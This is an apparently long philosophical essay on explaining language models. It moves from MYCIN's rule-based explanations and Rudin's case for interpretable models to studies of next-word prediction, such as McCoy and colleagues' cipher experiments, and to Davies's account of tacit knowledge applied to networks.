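Budding and Zednik base the first step of their argument on the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group for the European Commission. In their reading, the guidelines require people to be able to describe and control a system's behaviour accurately. Budding and Zednik give the examples of a bank, which has to be able to predict that its credit scoring will treat women and men equally, and a carmaker, which has to know how to intervene if its vision system fails to detect cyclists.

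This interpretation covers only part of the guidelines. Their seven requirements include human oversight, reliability and transparency, but also privacy and accountability, which are not simply matters of prediction or control. The guidelines also allow a person to oversee the system by taking part in its decisions or staying in command of it. A bank employee who can overrule a score has that kind of control without knowing anything about the network.

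Control does not always require a cognitive model either. The carmaker could retrain its system with more pictures of cyclists, just as OpenAI reduced the goblins without editing the network's internal parts. But it is hard to know in which situations such a repair will work. The retrained system might detect cyclists by their helmets and pass every test in which the riders wear one. If engineers knew which internal features led to the label "cyclist", they could anticipate the failure with riders without helmets before it happened on a road.

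People also trust some systems without an explanation, such as satellite navigation, machine translation and search engines, as Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explaining Explaining*. Some philosophers go further and hold that enough reliability can justify using opaque systems even when the stakes are high. But a system's record only shows how reliable it is under conditions like those in which it was tested. The newsgroup classifier, for example, had an excellent record but did worse when Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on web pages.

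Explanations can also help by reducing trust. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning, and ten of the students trusted it. After seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, only three still did. A top-down method was enough because the students only had to decide whether to use the classifier.

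Budding and Zednik's first step is therefore too strong as a general rule. It is most plausible for systems that make important decisions about inputs nobody can test in advance, and many uses of language models fit that description. In an earlier talk with the same title, in October 2023, Zednik based the argument on fairness, robustness and high performance instead. This avoids disputes about what trust requires, but the three values are not equally good reasons to want a cognitive model. A bank can largely check whether its system treats women and men equally by comparing outputs. Robustness is a better reason to look inside the system, because it concerns how the system behaves in conditions the bank has not yet encountered.

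### The division of methods since 2024

The division into top-down and bottom-up methods was never complete. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) describes tree-extraction methods that also use internal features of the systems they imitate. Budding and Zednik exempt causal abstraction and mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's internal parameters what algorithm it has learned. In *Toward Cognitive Models in Explainable AI*, an abstract for a related talk, they wrote that cognitive models "remain elusive" in explainable AI but that mechanistic interpretability had made first steps.

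Later research on language models has often combined the two sides, as the 2026 study of questions about state capitals did. The division is out of date as a description of such research, although LIME and its variants remain in use. It is still useful for classifying evidence. Evidence for an explanation of a language model may come from behaviour, from interventions on internal parts, or from both, and a method that could supply both kinds does not always do so.

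### Cognitive models that people cannot read

Budding and Zednik call a model interpretable if it is fairly small and simple and its parts mean something to a human investigator. They do not require cognitive models to be interpretable, and they note that many of the best ones, including many neural networks, are not.

Without such a requirement, the dual constraint is easy to satisfy. An exact copy of a language model satisfies it, because the copy produces the same outputs as the original and responds in the same way to every intervention. Budding and Zednik could reply that a cognitive model must be abstract, which rules out a copy. But a network half the size, with matching internal variables, might qualify even if it were just as hard to interpret. Engineers could use it to test repairs with less computation, so it would help with prediction and control. By Zednik's account of opacity,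 however, the original system would remain opaque to them, because they would not know which elements explain its behaviour.

An explanation based on a cognitive model must therefore be interpretable, at least to the person who is supposed to understand the system, even though the cognitive model itself need not be. LIME and TREPAN both limit the size of their models for this reason. Wu and colleagues use a strict standard that requires a person to be able to work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. A model of a single ability might meet this standard, but a model of everything a large language model does could not.

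### Simple models from the start

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that organisations should use models that people can read in the first place, which would make much of this work unnecessary. If a surrogate matched a system perfectly, the organisation could use the surrogate instead. Otherwise the surrogate is wrong about the system in some cases, such as one in ten if the two agree 90% of the time.

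A surrogate may also rely on facts that the system does not use, as the analyst's rule about house moves does. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the tool's scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history, and that if COMPAS uses age and history nonlinearly, a linear model could wrongly show a further dependence on race.

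COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a machine-learned model with three rules was about equally accurate on data from a Florida county, according to Rudin. The simpler model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Models with fewer factors also leave less room for clerical errors. If staff have a 1% chance of entering each of 130 factors wrongly, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. Rudin suggests a rule against using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a 2021 survey, predicts that organisations could rarely, if ever, use opaque models for high-stakes decisions under such a rule.

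Rudin admits that readable models can take a lot of computation and expertise to build. Her claim that they need not be less accurate is strongest for structured data, such as tables whose columns have a clear meaning. Her advice is convincing for the invented bank, since the bank could apply the 40% rule directly.

Language models are a harder case because text is not a table of meaningful facts, and nobody has a short list of rules that can read and write as well as they do. Rudin's point about perfect surrogates also has less force here. A two-step model of how a network finds state capitals could be entirely right about that ability but could not replace the network, which does much else. A bank could still follow part of her advice by having a language model extract incomes and debts from applicants' letters, then applying a published rule to the figures. Its staff could check each figure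 against the letter, but they would still need an account of how the language model works to know which kinds of letters it was likely to misread.

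## Explaining a program by its written rules or by its training objective

An obvious way to explain how a system works is to describe what its designers put into it. Designers gave some medical programs of the 1970s a set of written rules. They give a language model mainly training text and an objective, the quantity that training increases or decreases, such as the next-word loss. People understand rules and objectives fairly well because people wrote them. But a rule-based program applies its rules whenever it runs, whereas a language model does not calculate its training loss when it answers a question. Deleting a rule could therefore change the program's next answer, while changing the loss formula after training would have no effect on the language model until it was trained again.

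### MYCIN's answers to "why" and "how"

MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University developed in the 1970s, advised doctors on infections and antibiotics. The team wrote its rules, about 400 in all, with medical experts. Under one rule, a round shape and a negative Gram stain (a laboratory test that sorts bacteria by colour) are strong evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that an organism is *Neisseria*. To identify an organism, MYCIN checked the conditions of the rules that could establish its identity. When it could not yet decide whether a condition was met, it made that a new goal and looked up the rules for it. For some goals, it asked the doctor.

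*Methods for Generating Explanations*, a chapter by Scott, Clancey and colleagues based on a 1977 paper, describes how the program explained its reasoning. The program kept a record of every goal it pursued and every rule it tried. It could translate any rule into English because the team had built the rules from 60 basic expressions, each with an English template.

In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor typed WHY. The program replied that the answer would help determine the organism's category. It had already established three facts about the organism, including its Gram stain and rod shape. If the infection had also begun outside hospital, rule 037 would give strong evidence that the organism belonged to the family Enterobacteriaceae. When the doctor typed WHY again, the program moved up one step in its reasoning and displayed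 rule 003, which used the category to identify the organism. The command HOW traced the reasoning in the other direction. When the doctor asked how the program had established the Gram stain, it answered that the doctor had supplied it in answer to question 11.

These explanations were faithful because they cited the rules the program used. They also supported intervention, since anyone who disagreed with rule 037 could change it and run the case again. The explanations didn't require a theory of how doctors think. Scott and colleagues wrote that such a program "need not be a psychological model". They wanted the program and a human expert to use similar knowledge to reach similar answers.

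### What the tetracycline rule leaves out

William Clancey, a member of the team, then built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. He expected MYCIN's explanations to be useful and was surprised by how little they offered a student. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1981) gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under 8. MYCIN could state this rule and the patient's age, but it could not explain why the rule was right, because it had no information that tetracycline binds to growing bones and teeth, that it can permanently blacken the teeth, or that people do not want this.

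Someone who knows the reason for a rule also knows when to break it. Clancey (1986) points out in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* that tetracycline might save a child's life if no other drug were available. MYCIN could fully explain why it rejected tetracycline, but not why anyone should reject it. The invented bank has the same problem if it tells an applicant about its 40% limit but cannot say why the limit is 40%.

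MYCIN's rules also left out some facts about how the program worked. One rule suggests a particular bacterium if the patient is an adult and an alcoholic. Alcoholism is the evidence, and the age condition only stops the program from asking whether a child drinks, but the rule doesn't mark this difference. The order of MYCIN's questions was equally hard to interpret, because the program tried the rules for each goal in numerical order. It could ask about crowded housing, then alcohol, then hospital infections, while jumping between organisms. If a student asked why one question came before another, the correct answer was often that its rule had a lower number.

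Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into strategy, structure and support. Strategy determines which hypotheses to pursue first. Structure consists of the categories by which a doctor finds the relevant rules, such as reasons not to give a drug. Support is the justification of a rule. Justifications can be extended indefinitely, and the one for the tetracycline rule soon leads into chemical bonding. They also may not describe how doctors reason. When the researchers asked physicians to justify rules they followed, the physicians very often could not, or answered slowly and tentatively. Medical students used to remember that low glucose in spinal fluid suggests a bacterial infection by imagining that bacteria eat the glucose. Biologists have discredited that explanation, but Clancey still considered it a useful memory aid.

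### NEOMYCIN as a model of diagnosis

Clancey's solution was to rebuild the program. *NEOMYCIN* (Clancey and Letsinger, 1981) presents the result as a psychological model of diagnosis. In records of experts working on the same cases as MYCIN, Clancey and Letsinger found that the experts organised and used their knowledge differently from the program. MYCIN started with the most general question, whether there was an infection, and worked down to particular organisms. A physician who hears that a patient has a stiff neck may immediately think of meningitis and ask about headaches.

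NEOMYCIN had special rules for such jumps, kept a changing list of the hypotheses under consideration, and stored its strategy separately from its medical facts. Under one strategic rule, when two diseases on the list differed in some feature of how they develop, the program asked a question that distinguished them. The rule did not mention any particular disease. In a sample case, to find out whether the patient had leukaemia, the program first asked whether anything had weakened the patient's defences, because a "no" would have ruled out leukaemia along with other conditions. A later version of the explanation system answered WHY by describing strategic steps like these.

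NEOMYCIN was an early attempt to ground explanations in a cognitive model. Its strategic rules described both how experts diagnose and how the program did. They were guaranteed to be correct about the program because the program ran them, but their accuracy about experts depended on evidence, and Clancey did not claim that people go through such general rules every time. No psychological model of diagnosis is similarly guaranteed to describe how a language model diagnoses.

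A perfect description of a program can still be a poor description of the experts whose knowledge it draws on. In the 1970s, Clancey labelled his printout of Mycin's rules "What Mycin Knows". In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) corrects this label, writing that the printout contained the team's representations of what three physicians knew.

### Statistical language models before the transformer

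People sometimes tell the history of AI as a move from rules that anyone could read to statistics that nobody can. But statistical language models are older than MYCIN. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon produced English-like text from the frequencies of word pairs, and in the 1970s engineers at IBM used similar models to recognise speech. These are n-gram models, which predict a word from the n − 1 words before it. A model with n = 3 uses two preceding words:

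P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = count(w₁ w₂ w₃) / count(w₁ w₂)

If "the patient" occurs 1,000 times in the training text and "has" follows it 120 times, the model gives "has" a probability of 0.12. Among models that use only the two preceding words, one with these ratios as its probabilities has the lowest next-word loss on the training text. In practice, engineers adjust the ratios to allow for word combinations that the text does not contain.

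"It just predicts the next word" is nearly a full explanation of an n-gram model, because the objective and the training text determine its whole procedure, which is to look up a number in a table. Someone who wants to know why the model predicted "has" can find the table entry and the sentences it came from.

Around 1990 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained small recurrent neural networks to predict the next word. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and combines it with a vector that carries information about earlier words. Elman found that these vectors grouped nouns together and verbs together, although he had not labeled the words by part of speech. In 2017 Google researchers introduced transformers, which replaced this word-by-word memory with attention.

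N-gram models and transformers have nearly the same training objective, but an n-gram model predicts by reading a table, while a transformer uses a procedure that engineers cannot simply look up. Language models became opaque when they began to learn their own internal representations, long after they had become statistical. Rules and statistics are also compatible. Engineers can couple a language model to a system of written rules, and a network may follow a rule that nobody wrote.

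### Predicting errors from the objective

We can still predict how a system will behave from its objective, even if the objective does not determine the procedure. Biologists reason in a similar way about animals. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds a year and have to find them again, so we would expect them to have better spatial memories than scrub jays, which depend much less on stored food. Experiments have confirmed this. McCoy and colleagues give this example in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), the longer first version of their study of next-word prediction, or autoregression.

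The published version, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, derives its predictions from Bayes' rule. Given some input, a language model should prefer the output with the highest probability:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The full rule also divides by P(input), but P(input) is the same for every candidate output, so it does not affect which one is most probable. P(output) is the probability of the output as a piece of text, regardless of the input. P(input | output) is the probability of the input if that output is the right one.

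Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!" Only one sentence can produce a given coded message, so P(input | output) is 1 for that sentence and 0 for all others, and P(output) should make no difference.

However, a network's estimates are rarely exactly 0 or 1. Suppose a coded message means "their names were chanted for security reasons". The network might estimate P(input | output) at 0.9 for this sentence and 0.01 for the same sentence with "changed" instead of "chanted". If the version with "changed" is 1,000 times as probable as a piece of text, multiplying each estimate by the sentence's probability gives products in the ratio 0.9 to 10, so the wrong sentence scores higher. These numbers are invented, but when McCoy and colleagues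 gave GPT-4 a coded message with this meaning, it did answer "changed". On a set of such messages, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the more probable sentence more often than the correct one.

The derivation leads to three predictions. Models should be more accurate when the right answer is probable text. They should also do better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones, because they have seen too few examples of the rare ones to estimate P(input | output) well. The probability of the input should matter less, since networks can often handle unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones.

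### Ciphers, counting and birthdays

McCoy and colleagues tested five models on 11 tasks. For the cipher task, they used news sentences as the probable answers. They replaced some words with unlikely ones to make less probable answers, then shuffled the words to make the least probable. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the probable sentences but only 13% of the least probable ones. When reversing the order of words in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was a probable sentence and 53% if it was an improbable one.

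Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 counted lists of 30 letters with 97% accuracy but lists of 29 letters with only 17%. The number 30 is more common in text than 29. Since small numbers are generally more common than large ones, McCoy and colleagues tested whether the effect might have been due to size. They chose numbers that were at least twice as common as each of the two numbers below and above them, then compared the models' accuracy on these numbers and their neighbours. The average size was the same in both groups, but the models were still much more accurate on the common numbers.

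The frequency of the task also mattered. There are 25 possible shifts, and the most common in web text are 1, 3 and 13. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with each of these shifts but fewer than 3% with any other. It decoded one message about a university professor, which had a shift of 10, as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. This fits the derivation. If the network can get almost no information from the coded text, its answer depends on P(output), which is high for famous quotations.

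Perhaps the best evidence comes from comparing encoding with decoding. In rot-13 they are the same operation, because 13 is half of 26, so the difficulty of the operation cannot explain why GPT-4 decoded 51% of probable sentences but encoded only 21% of them. Decoding produces ordinary English, while encoding produces strings such as "Fgnl urer!", which are very improbable as text.

The input usually had little effect, as predicted. The exception was a task in which models had to give a public figure's birthday. GPT-4 gave the right birthday for 99% of the people mentioned most on web pages and 23% of those mentioned least. Nobody can work out a birthday from a name, so a network without web access must have learned it in training.

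Some results fit less well. Claude 3 decoded several rare shifts accurately, which suggests that it had learned a more general procedure. Gemini 1.0 failed at almost all the ciphers, so its results cannot show whether frequency mattered. The researchers used public web text to estimate how common each number and task was, because OpenAI had not released GPT-4's training data. The direct test would have been to train a second GPT-4 on text in which 29 was as common as 30, but nobody did this.

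McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that any are impossible. They also expect the same sensitivity to probability in any system that models the distribution of text, so the experiments do not show that next-word prediction in particular is the cause. People also find probable sentences easier to process. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the effect is weaker in humans, but they did not give people the same tests.

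### Models trained to reason

The percentages for GPT-4 come from an old version, dated June 2023, that had to answer directly, without writing out its reasoning or running code. A follow-up, *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024), asked GPT-4 to decode ciphers step by step. The probability of the answer and memorised examples still affected its accuracy, but it was almost perfect at an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters. GPT-4 could therefore do the necessary arithmetic, and its failure with letters did not show that it lacked the procedure. This is a good reason not to infer that a model is unable to do a task just because the task is rare.

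Another follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested o1, a model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. On the cipher, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. o1 was much better than earlier models at rare tasks, and at first seemed to do equally well on rare and common ones.

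The researchers suspected that these tasks were too easy to reveal a difference, so they asked o1 to sort lists in which every word began with "i". On these lists, it did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order, which is rarer in text. With less probable sentences, it also did better at a shift of 13 than at a shift of 12.

The amount o1 wrote before answering also differed between tasks. OpenAI hid this reasoning but disclosed its length in tokens. When o1 formed acronyms, it was right every time with the first letters of words and 99.9% of the time with the second letters, but it used far more tokens for the second letters. Psychologists similarly use reaction times to detect difficulties that do not show up as errors. o1 also used far more tokens for the cipher's rare shift than for its common one. The other three pairs of common and rare tasks showed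 almost no difference.

OpenAI released the tested version of o1 in September 2024, so its scores don't show how accurate models are in late 2026. Researchers can still use the method on newer models if they find tasks hard enough to cause errors, or if they compare the length of the reasoning. The prediction does not apply when a model writes and runs a program to decode the message, because the program shifts the letters the same way whether or not the sentence is probable. McCoy and colleagues had already noticed informally that GPT-4 did much better on their tasks when it could run code.

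### The dispute over "just next-word prediction"

In their 2023 version, McCoy and colleagues recommend treating a language model that solves mathematical problems as a next-word predictor that someone is using for mathematics. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, reject describing language models only as next-word predictors. They compare the models with two household products. Play-Doh was originally a wallpaper cleaner, but it became a toy when children began to play with it and the manufacturer adapted it for them, for example by adding colours. WD-40 was designed to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but Grzankowski and colleagues think it is still only a water displacer, since the company does not seem to have changed the formula for that use. On their view, language models are like Play-Doh because post-training adapts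 them to answer questions and give advice.

The argument is convincing about what a chatbot is for, and McCoy and colleagues could accept it, since they left post-training for later work. But it only replaces one description of the problem the system solves with another. Knowing that a chatbot's function is to answer questions doesn't tell us how it finds the answers, just as knowing that Play-Doh is a toy doesn't tell us what it is made of. The argument is also no reason to call a base model anything more than a next-word predictor.

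Grzankowski and colleagues' second argument concerns explanation. They imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict the next word, so next-word prediction cannot explain why only the first is good at naming pitchers from the 1970s. They compare people who explain models only by next-word prediction to biologists who tried to explain all of evolution by competition between genes and overlooked how genes work together in an organism.

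The baseball example counts against explanations based on the training objective alone, but not against the account given by McCoy and colleagues, who define the problem by the objective, the training text and the network's design together. The two models have different training texts, which is enough to explain the difference.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Kelly, 2026) gives the example of induction heads, which form quite suddenly, early in training. At the same time, the network becomes much better at learning from examples in its prompt. The objective, the kind of text and the design of the network stay the same throughout, so none of them describes what changed in the network. Kelly argues that an objective constrains a system but does not describe the system that satisfies it. Calling a language model a pattern matcher is like calling a river "just gravity acting on water", which is true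 but does not explain the river's course.

At least two procedures could produce the counting errors. A network might keep a running count and fall back on a common number when it loses track, or it might never count and instead estimate the length of the list and choose a common number nearby. Both procedures would make it answer "30" too often for lists of 29 letters, so predicting the error from the training objective doesn't reveal which one the network uses. An engineer who wanted to repair the network by changing its internal parts would need to know. To find out, she could look for an internal value that increases by one with each letter, change it partway through the list, and see whether the answer changes by the same amount.

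Kelly also finds the existing alternatives incomplete. Research on internal circuits describes only parts of the system, and comparisons with human thought describe its behaviour but leave out the mechanism. Kelly proposes that language models compress the patterns of human writing but lose the links between particular claims and their evidence. This might explain why a model can produce a perfectly formatted reference to an article that does not exist. The proposal is still too general to count as a cognitive model, because it does not specify steps that anyone could test by intervention. For example, a system that compresses text could count letters in either of the ways just described.

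The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. McCoy and colleagues call their approach complementary to research on representations and mechanisms, and Kelly accepts that the training objective explains many failures on rare tasks. They differ mainly over whether "next-word prediction system" is a good description of what a language model is.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to doubt that a model looks only one word ahead, as the word "just" can also suggest. A model that predicted every next token perfectly would also generate whole documents with the right frequencies. Real models are imperfect, but the paper shows that if a test can distinguish a model's passages from real text, the model's next-token loss can be reduced.

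Suppose a model writes detective stories in which the culprit's name often changes between chapters, and a simple test detects this. Other next-token probabilities would then fit real stories better, and the training objective favours them. This result describes what a low loss requires over long passages, but not how a network keeps track of the culprit.

### What the objective still explains after post-training

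A chatbot is trained on several objectives, and each may leave traces in its behaviour. The goblins in ChatGPT's answers came from a reward in post-training, and no one would have expected them from next-word prediction alone. McCoy and colleagues draw the same lesson from o1. Training for reasoning explains why it did so well on rare tasks, and next-word prediction probably explains why improbable answers remained harder. They think o1 probably had a lot of next-word training, although OpenAI did not state this explicitly in its documentation.

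There is also a mathematical reason why the first objective can continue to matter. Some reinforcement learning methods reward good answers but penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier probabilities. If training worked perfectly, the new probabilities would be:

P_new(output | input) ∝ P_old(output | input) × e^(reward/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. Like P(output) in Bayes' rule, the old probability is a starting point that the reward has to overcome. Suppose the right answer to a question had an old probability of 0.001 and a common wrong answer had 0.9, and the reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. If β is 0.2, the reward multiplies the right answer's probability relative to the wrong one's by about 148, but the wrong answer is still about six times as probable. If β is 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the right answer becomes roughly 24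 times as probable as the wrong one.

Even without any penalty, an improbable answer can be hard to learn, because reinforcement learning usually rewards only answers that the model produces. An answer with a probability of 0.001 comes up about once in 1,000 attempts. Post-training can therefore remove the influence of next-word prediction on tasks that the model practises intensively and leave more of it on other tasks. McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways this influence could survive in o1. The model may make more mistakes when it has to write improbable text, including in its hidden reasoning, or it may favour lines of reasoning that lead to probable answers.

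Explaining a language model by its training objective is useful even to someone who knows nothing about the network's internal workings. If a bank used a language model to copy figures from applicants' letters, the objective would suggest where to look for errors. The bank could test letters with unusual amounts and see whether the model replaced them with common ones, for example by writing €900 instead of €897. The results would show the bank's staff which letters to check by hand, but not show an engineer which part of the network to repair.

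## Rules a network follows without storing them

MYCIN could display its tetracycline rule because the program stored it. A language model has no stored list of rules, but its answers often fit rules that people can state, such as "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris". Someone who explains an answer by citing such a rule may be describing a cause inside the network or only summarising its answers. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) uses the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge to distinguish the two cases.

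### Explicit rules, conformity and tacit knowledge

A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it stores the rule and retrieves it when computing its output, as MYCIN did. Conformity is much weaker, since it requires only that the outputs match the rule. Budding imagines a network that correctly sorts photographs of cats and dogs. If all the cats have pointy ears and slitted pupils, and all the dogs have floppy ears and round pupils, the network conforms equally well to a rule about ears and a rule about pupils. It may use neither feature and rely on something irrelevant, as the newsgroup classifier did with words from message headers.

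An investigator could test the network on a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils. If the output is "cat", the ear rule is wrong. But this result only improves the description of the network's behaviour, which might depend on some other feature of the eyes.

In 1970, the philosopher W. V. Quine raised a similar difficulty about the linguist Noam Chomsky's explanation of human speech. Chomsky held that grammatical rules guide what speakers say, and that speakers know these rules but can't state them. Quine pointed out that different sets of rules can fit the same speech, and asked how anyone could tell which set guides the speaker. For instance, one grammar might form questions by moving a word to the front of a statement, and another might build them directly. If both allow exactly the same sentences, a recording of everything a speaker ever says would not show which one the speaker follows.

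A system has tacit knowledge of a rule, in Davies's sense, when an internal structure corresponding to the rule causes its behaviour, even though the system does not store the rule. This places tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge and conformity. Philosophers dispute whether it counts as knowledge, which many associate with justified true beliefs and with having the relevant concepts. Budding keeps Davies's term but sets that dispute aside. She asks whether such structures exist and could explain what a language model does. A positive answer would not show that the model has beliefs.

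### Davies's three conditions

Budding's toy network completes sentences about landmarks with either "Paris" or "Berlin". Suppose it learned from ten sentences about the Eiffel Tower and ten about the Brandenburg Gate, and completes all twenty correctly.

Davies's condition of semantic description requires that a system's inputs and outputs stand for something. Sentences and city names do so by convention, so the toy network and any language model meet the condition. Describing the sentences by their meaning also reveals a pattern in them, since ten differently worded inputs concern a single fact, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

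The main condition is causal systematicity, which requires the ten inputs that share this pattern to reach their outputs through a shared cause. Davies calls this cause a causal common factor. In a causally systematic network, all the Eiffel Tower sentences pass through one internal structure and all the Brandenburg Gate sentences pass through another. A network that has memorised its training sentences instead has twenty separate routes, one from each sentence to its answer. Both networks give the same outputs for all twenty sentences.

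An intervention would distinguish the two networks. If an engineer changes the Eiffel Tower structure in the systematic network so that it leads to "Berlin", ten answers change and the other ten stay the same. If she changes one route in the memorising network, only one answer changes. This gives Davies an answer to Quine. Rules that fit the same behaviour can imply different internal causes, and we can find out by experiment which causes a system has.

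Davies defines causal systematicity relative to a pattern, so a network could have a common factor for every wording of the fact about the Eiffel Tower but not for, say, everything located in France. It would then have tacit knowledge of the narrow rule but not of the broad one.

The remaining condition, syntactic structure, concerns how the ten sentences all reach the same internal structure. Davies requires their representations to share a property that determines how the network processes them. "Syntactic" here refers to physical properties of the input, not to grammar. In the toy network, the property might be the activation of an input unit that turns on whenever a sentence mentions the Eiffel Tower.

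### Davies, Fodor and Pylyshyn on neural networks

Davies thought that neural networks with distributed representations fail this last condition. Such a network represents a word as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern varies with context. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky had described this variation in 1988. A network's pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs somewhat from its pattern in "a cup of coffee". If the patterns have no property in common, nothing ensures that the network processes them in the same way, so Davies declined to attribute tacit knowledge to it. This puts a network that handles new sentences well in the same category as a look-up table, although the account was supposed to separate systems that behave alike for different reasons.

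Some supporters of neural networks accepted a similar conclusion. Andy Clark's *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) describes their standard view, which came from Smolensky. On this view, a traditional theory of grammar correctly describes an idealised part of a network's behaviour, much as Newton's laws describe the motion of large objects. But the grammar does not explain the behaviour, because the network has neither explicit nor tacit knowledge of the grammar. If this view is right for language models, citing a rule can only tell us that a model's behaviour conforms to it.

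The best-known argument against neural networks as models of the mind came in 1988 from the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. They observed that people's abilities come in related groups. For example, anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A system that combines symbols has this property by design, because it can put the same symbols in a different order. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the neural networks of the time lacked this property and so could not be good models of human thought.

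Language models have weakened this argument considerably. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a 2019 model, had a syntactic structure that did not appear in its training data. Newer models can combine ideas that probably never occurred together in training, such as a mathematical proof and a Shakespearean poem. Networks trained from scratch on perfectly systematic examples still often fail to generalise systematically, so a new network design is not enough to produce this ability. Scale helps, and so does meta-learning, which uses many small learning problems to train a network to generalise from a few examples. Some failures remain, and a change in capitalisation or spelling, for instance, can lead a model to answer a dangerous request unsafely.

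Griffiths and colleagues conclude that symbolic systems such as grammar and logic remain useful at Marr's computational level, for describing the problem that people and networks solve. They doubt that the traditional evidence shows symbols at the algorithmic level, because networks without built-in symbols now behave in the same ways. Their conclusion is mainly about the human mind, but the reasoning applies equally to claims about language models. If something other than symbols can produce the same behaviour, a model's success with new sentences does not show that it has Davies's common factors.

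A network may also not need to be systematic in everything it does. For Queloz (2025), how systematic AI models should be, and when, depends on why people need systematic thought. For example, a bank needs a language model to treat two wordings of the same debt alike, but it may not need the model's puns to be systematic.

### Nearness in place of a shared property

Budding argues that Davies's condition of syntactic structure is too strict. In a language model, words with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. Budding therefore requires only that a network map inputs with similar meanings to nearby regions of its vector space. She argues that this nearness lets the network detect that the inputs are similar and guides them towards similar processing, even if their vectors have nothing exactly in common.

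Budding may concede more to Davies than she has to. In a transformer, the first vector for "coffee" is the same in every sentence, apart from position information that some designs add. The vectors for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" differ only later, when attention brings in the context. Since attention draws only on earlier positions, two sentences that begin with "The Eiffel Tower" have identical vectors for those words at every layer, however they continue. For inputs like these, a transformer can satisfy even Davies's strict condition.

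The weaker condition matters when two wordings have no tokens in common, as when a model has to treat "the Golden Gate Bridge" and "San Francisco's most famous landmark" as the same thing. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a feature, or direction in the space of activations, that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The feature became active for many descriptions of the bridge in several languages, and for pictures of it, but was most active only when the bridge was present. Such a shared internal property is close to what Davies asked for. But the model has to compute it from the words, so the embedding layer alone cannot provide it.

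Nearness also doesn't ensure that a network processes inputs in the same way. Embeddings reflect the contexts in which words occur, and "Paris" and "Berlin" occur in many of the same contexts, as do the names of their landmarks. Their vectors may therefore be close together even though the toy network has to send them to different answers. A sentence about the smaller Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas could also be very near a sentence about the original and still need another answer. The network must respond to some small differences and ignore other, larger ones, and the distance between vectors doesn't show which differences it ignores.

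Before transformers existed, Steven Phillips raised a more general objection in *Constituent similarity and systematicity*. Some researchers had tried to explain systematic behaviour by assuming that a network starts with similar representations for words of the same class. Phillips argued that this assumption cannot explain systematicity in general. Language models, by contrast, learn their embeddings while learning to use them, so nobody has to assume the similarity in advance. But an explanation must still show that the rest of the network uses the similarity correctly.

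Davies's shared property was supposed to guarantee that the inputs engage the same process, whereas the weakened condition requires only nearness, which makes this more likely. Budding supports the claim of similar processing with experiments in which researchers changed a network internally and found that the effects extended to other wordings. Those experiments test for causal systematicity. If a network passes them, we have little reason to ask separately whether its embeddings were near enough, and near embeddings would not make up for a failure.

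### Editing a single fact

Budding's main evidence is a 2022 study in which the computer scientist Kevin Meng and colleagues edited individual facts in GPT models, including an early open model called GPT-J. They first used a method called causal tracing to look for the parts of the network that mattered for a given fact. They corrupted the network's activations until it no longer gave the right answer to a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in". Then they restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. They found that the feed-forward parts of the middle layers were important.

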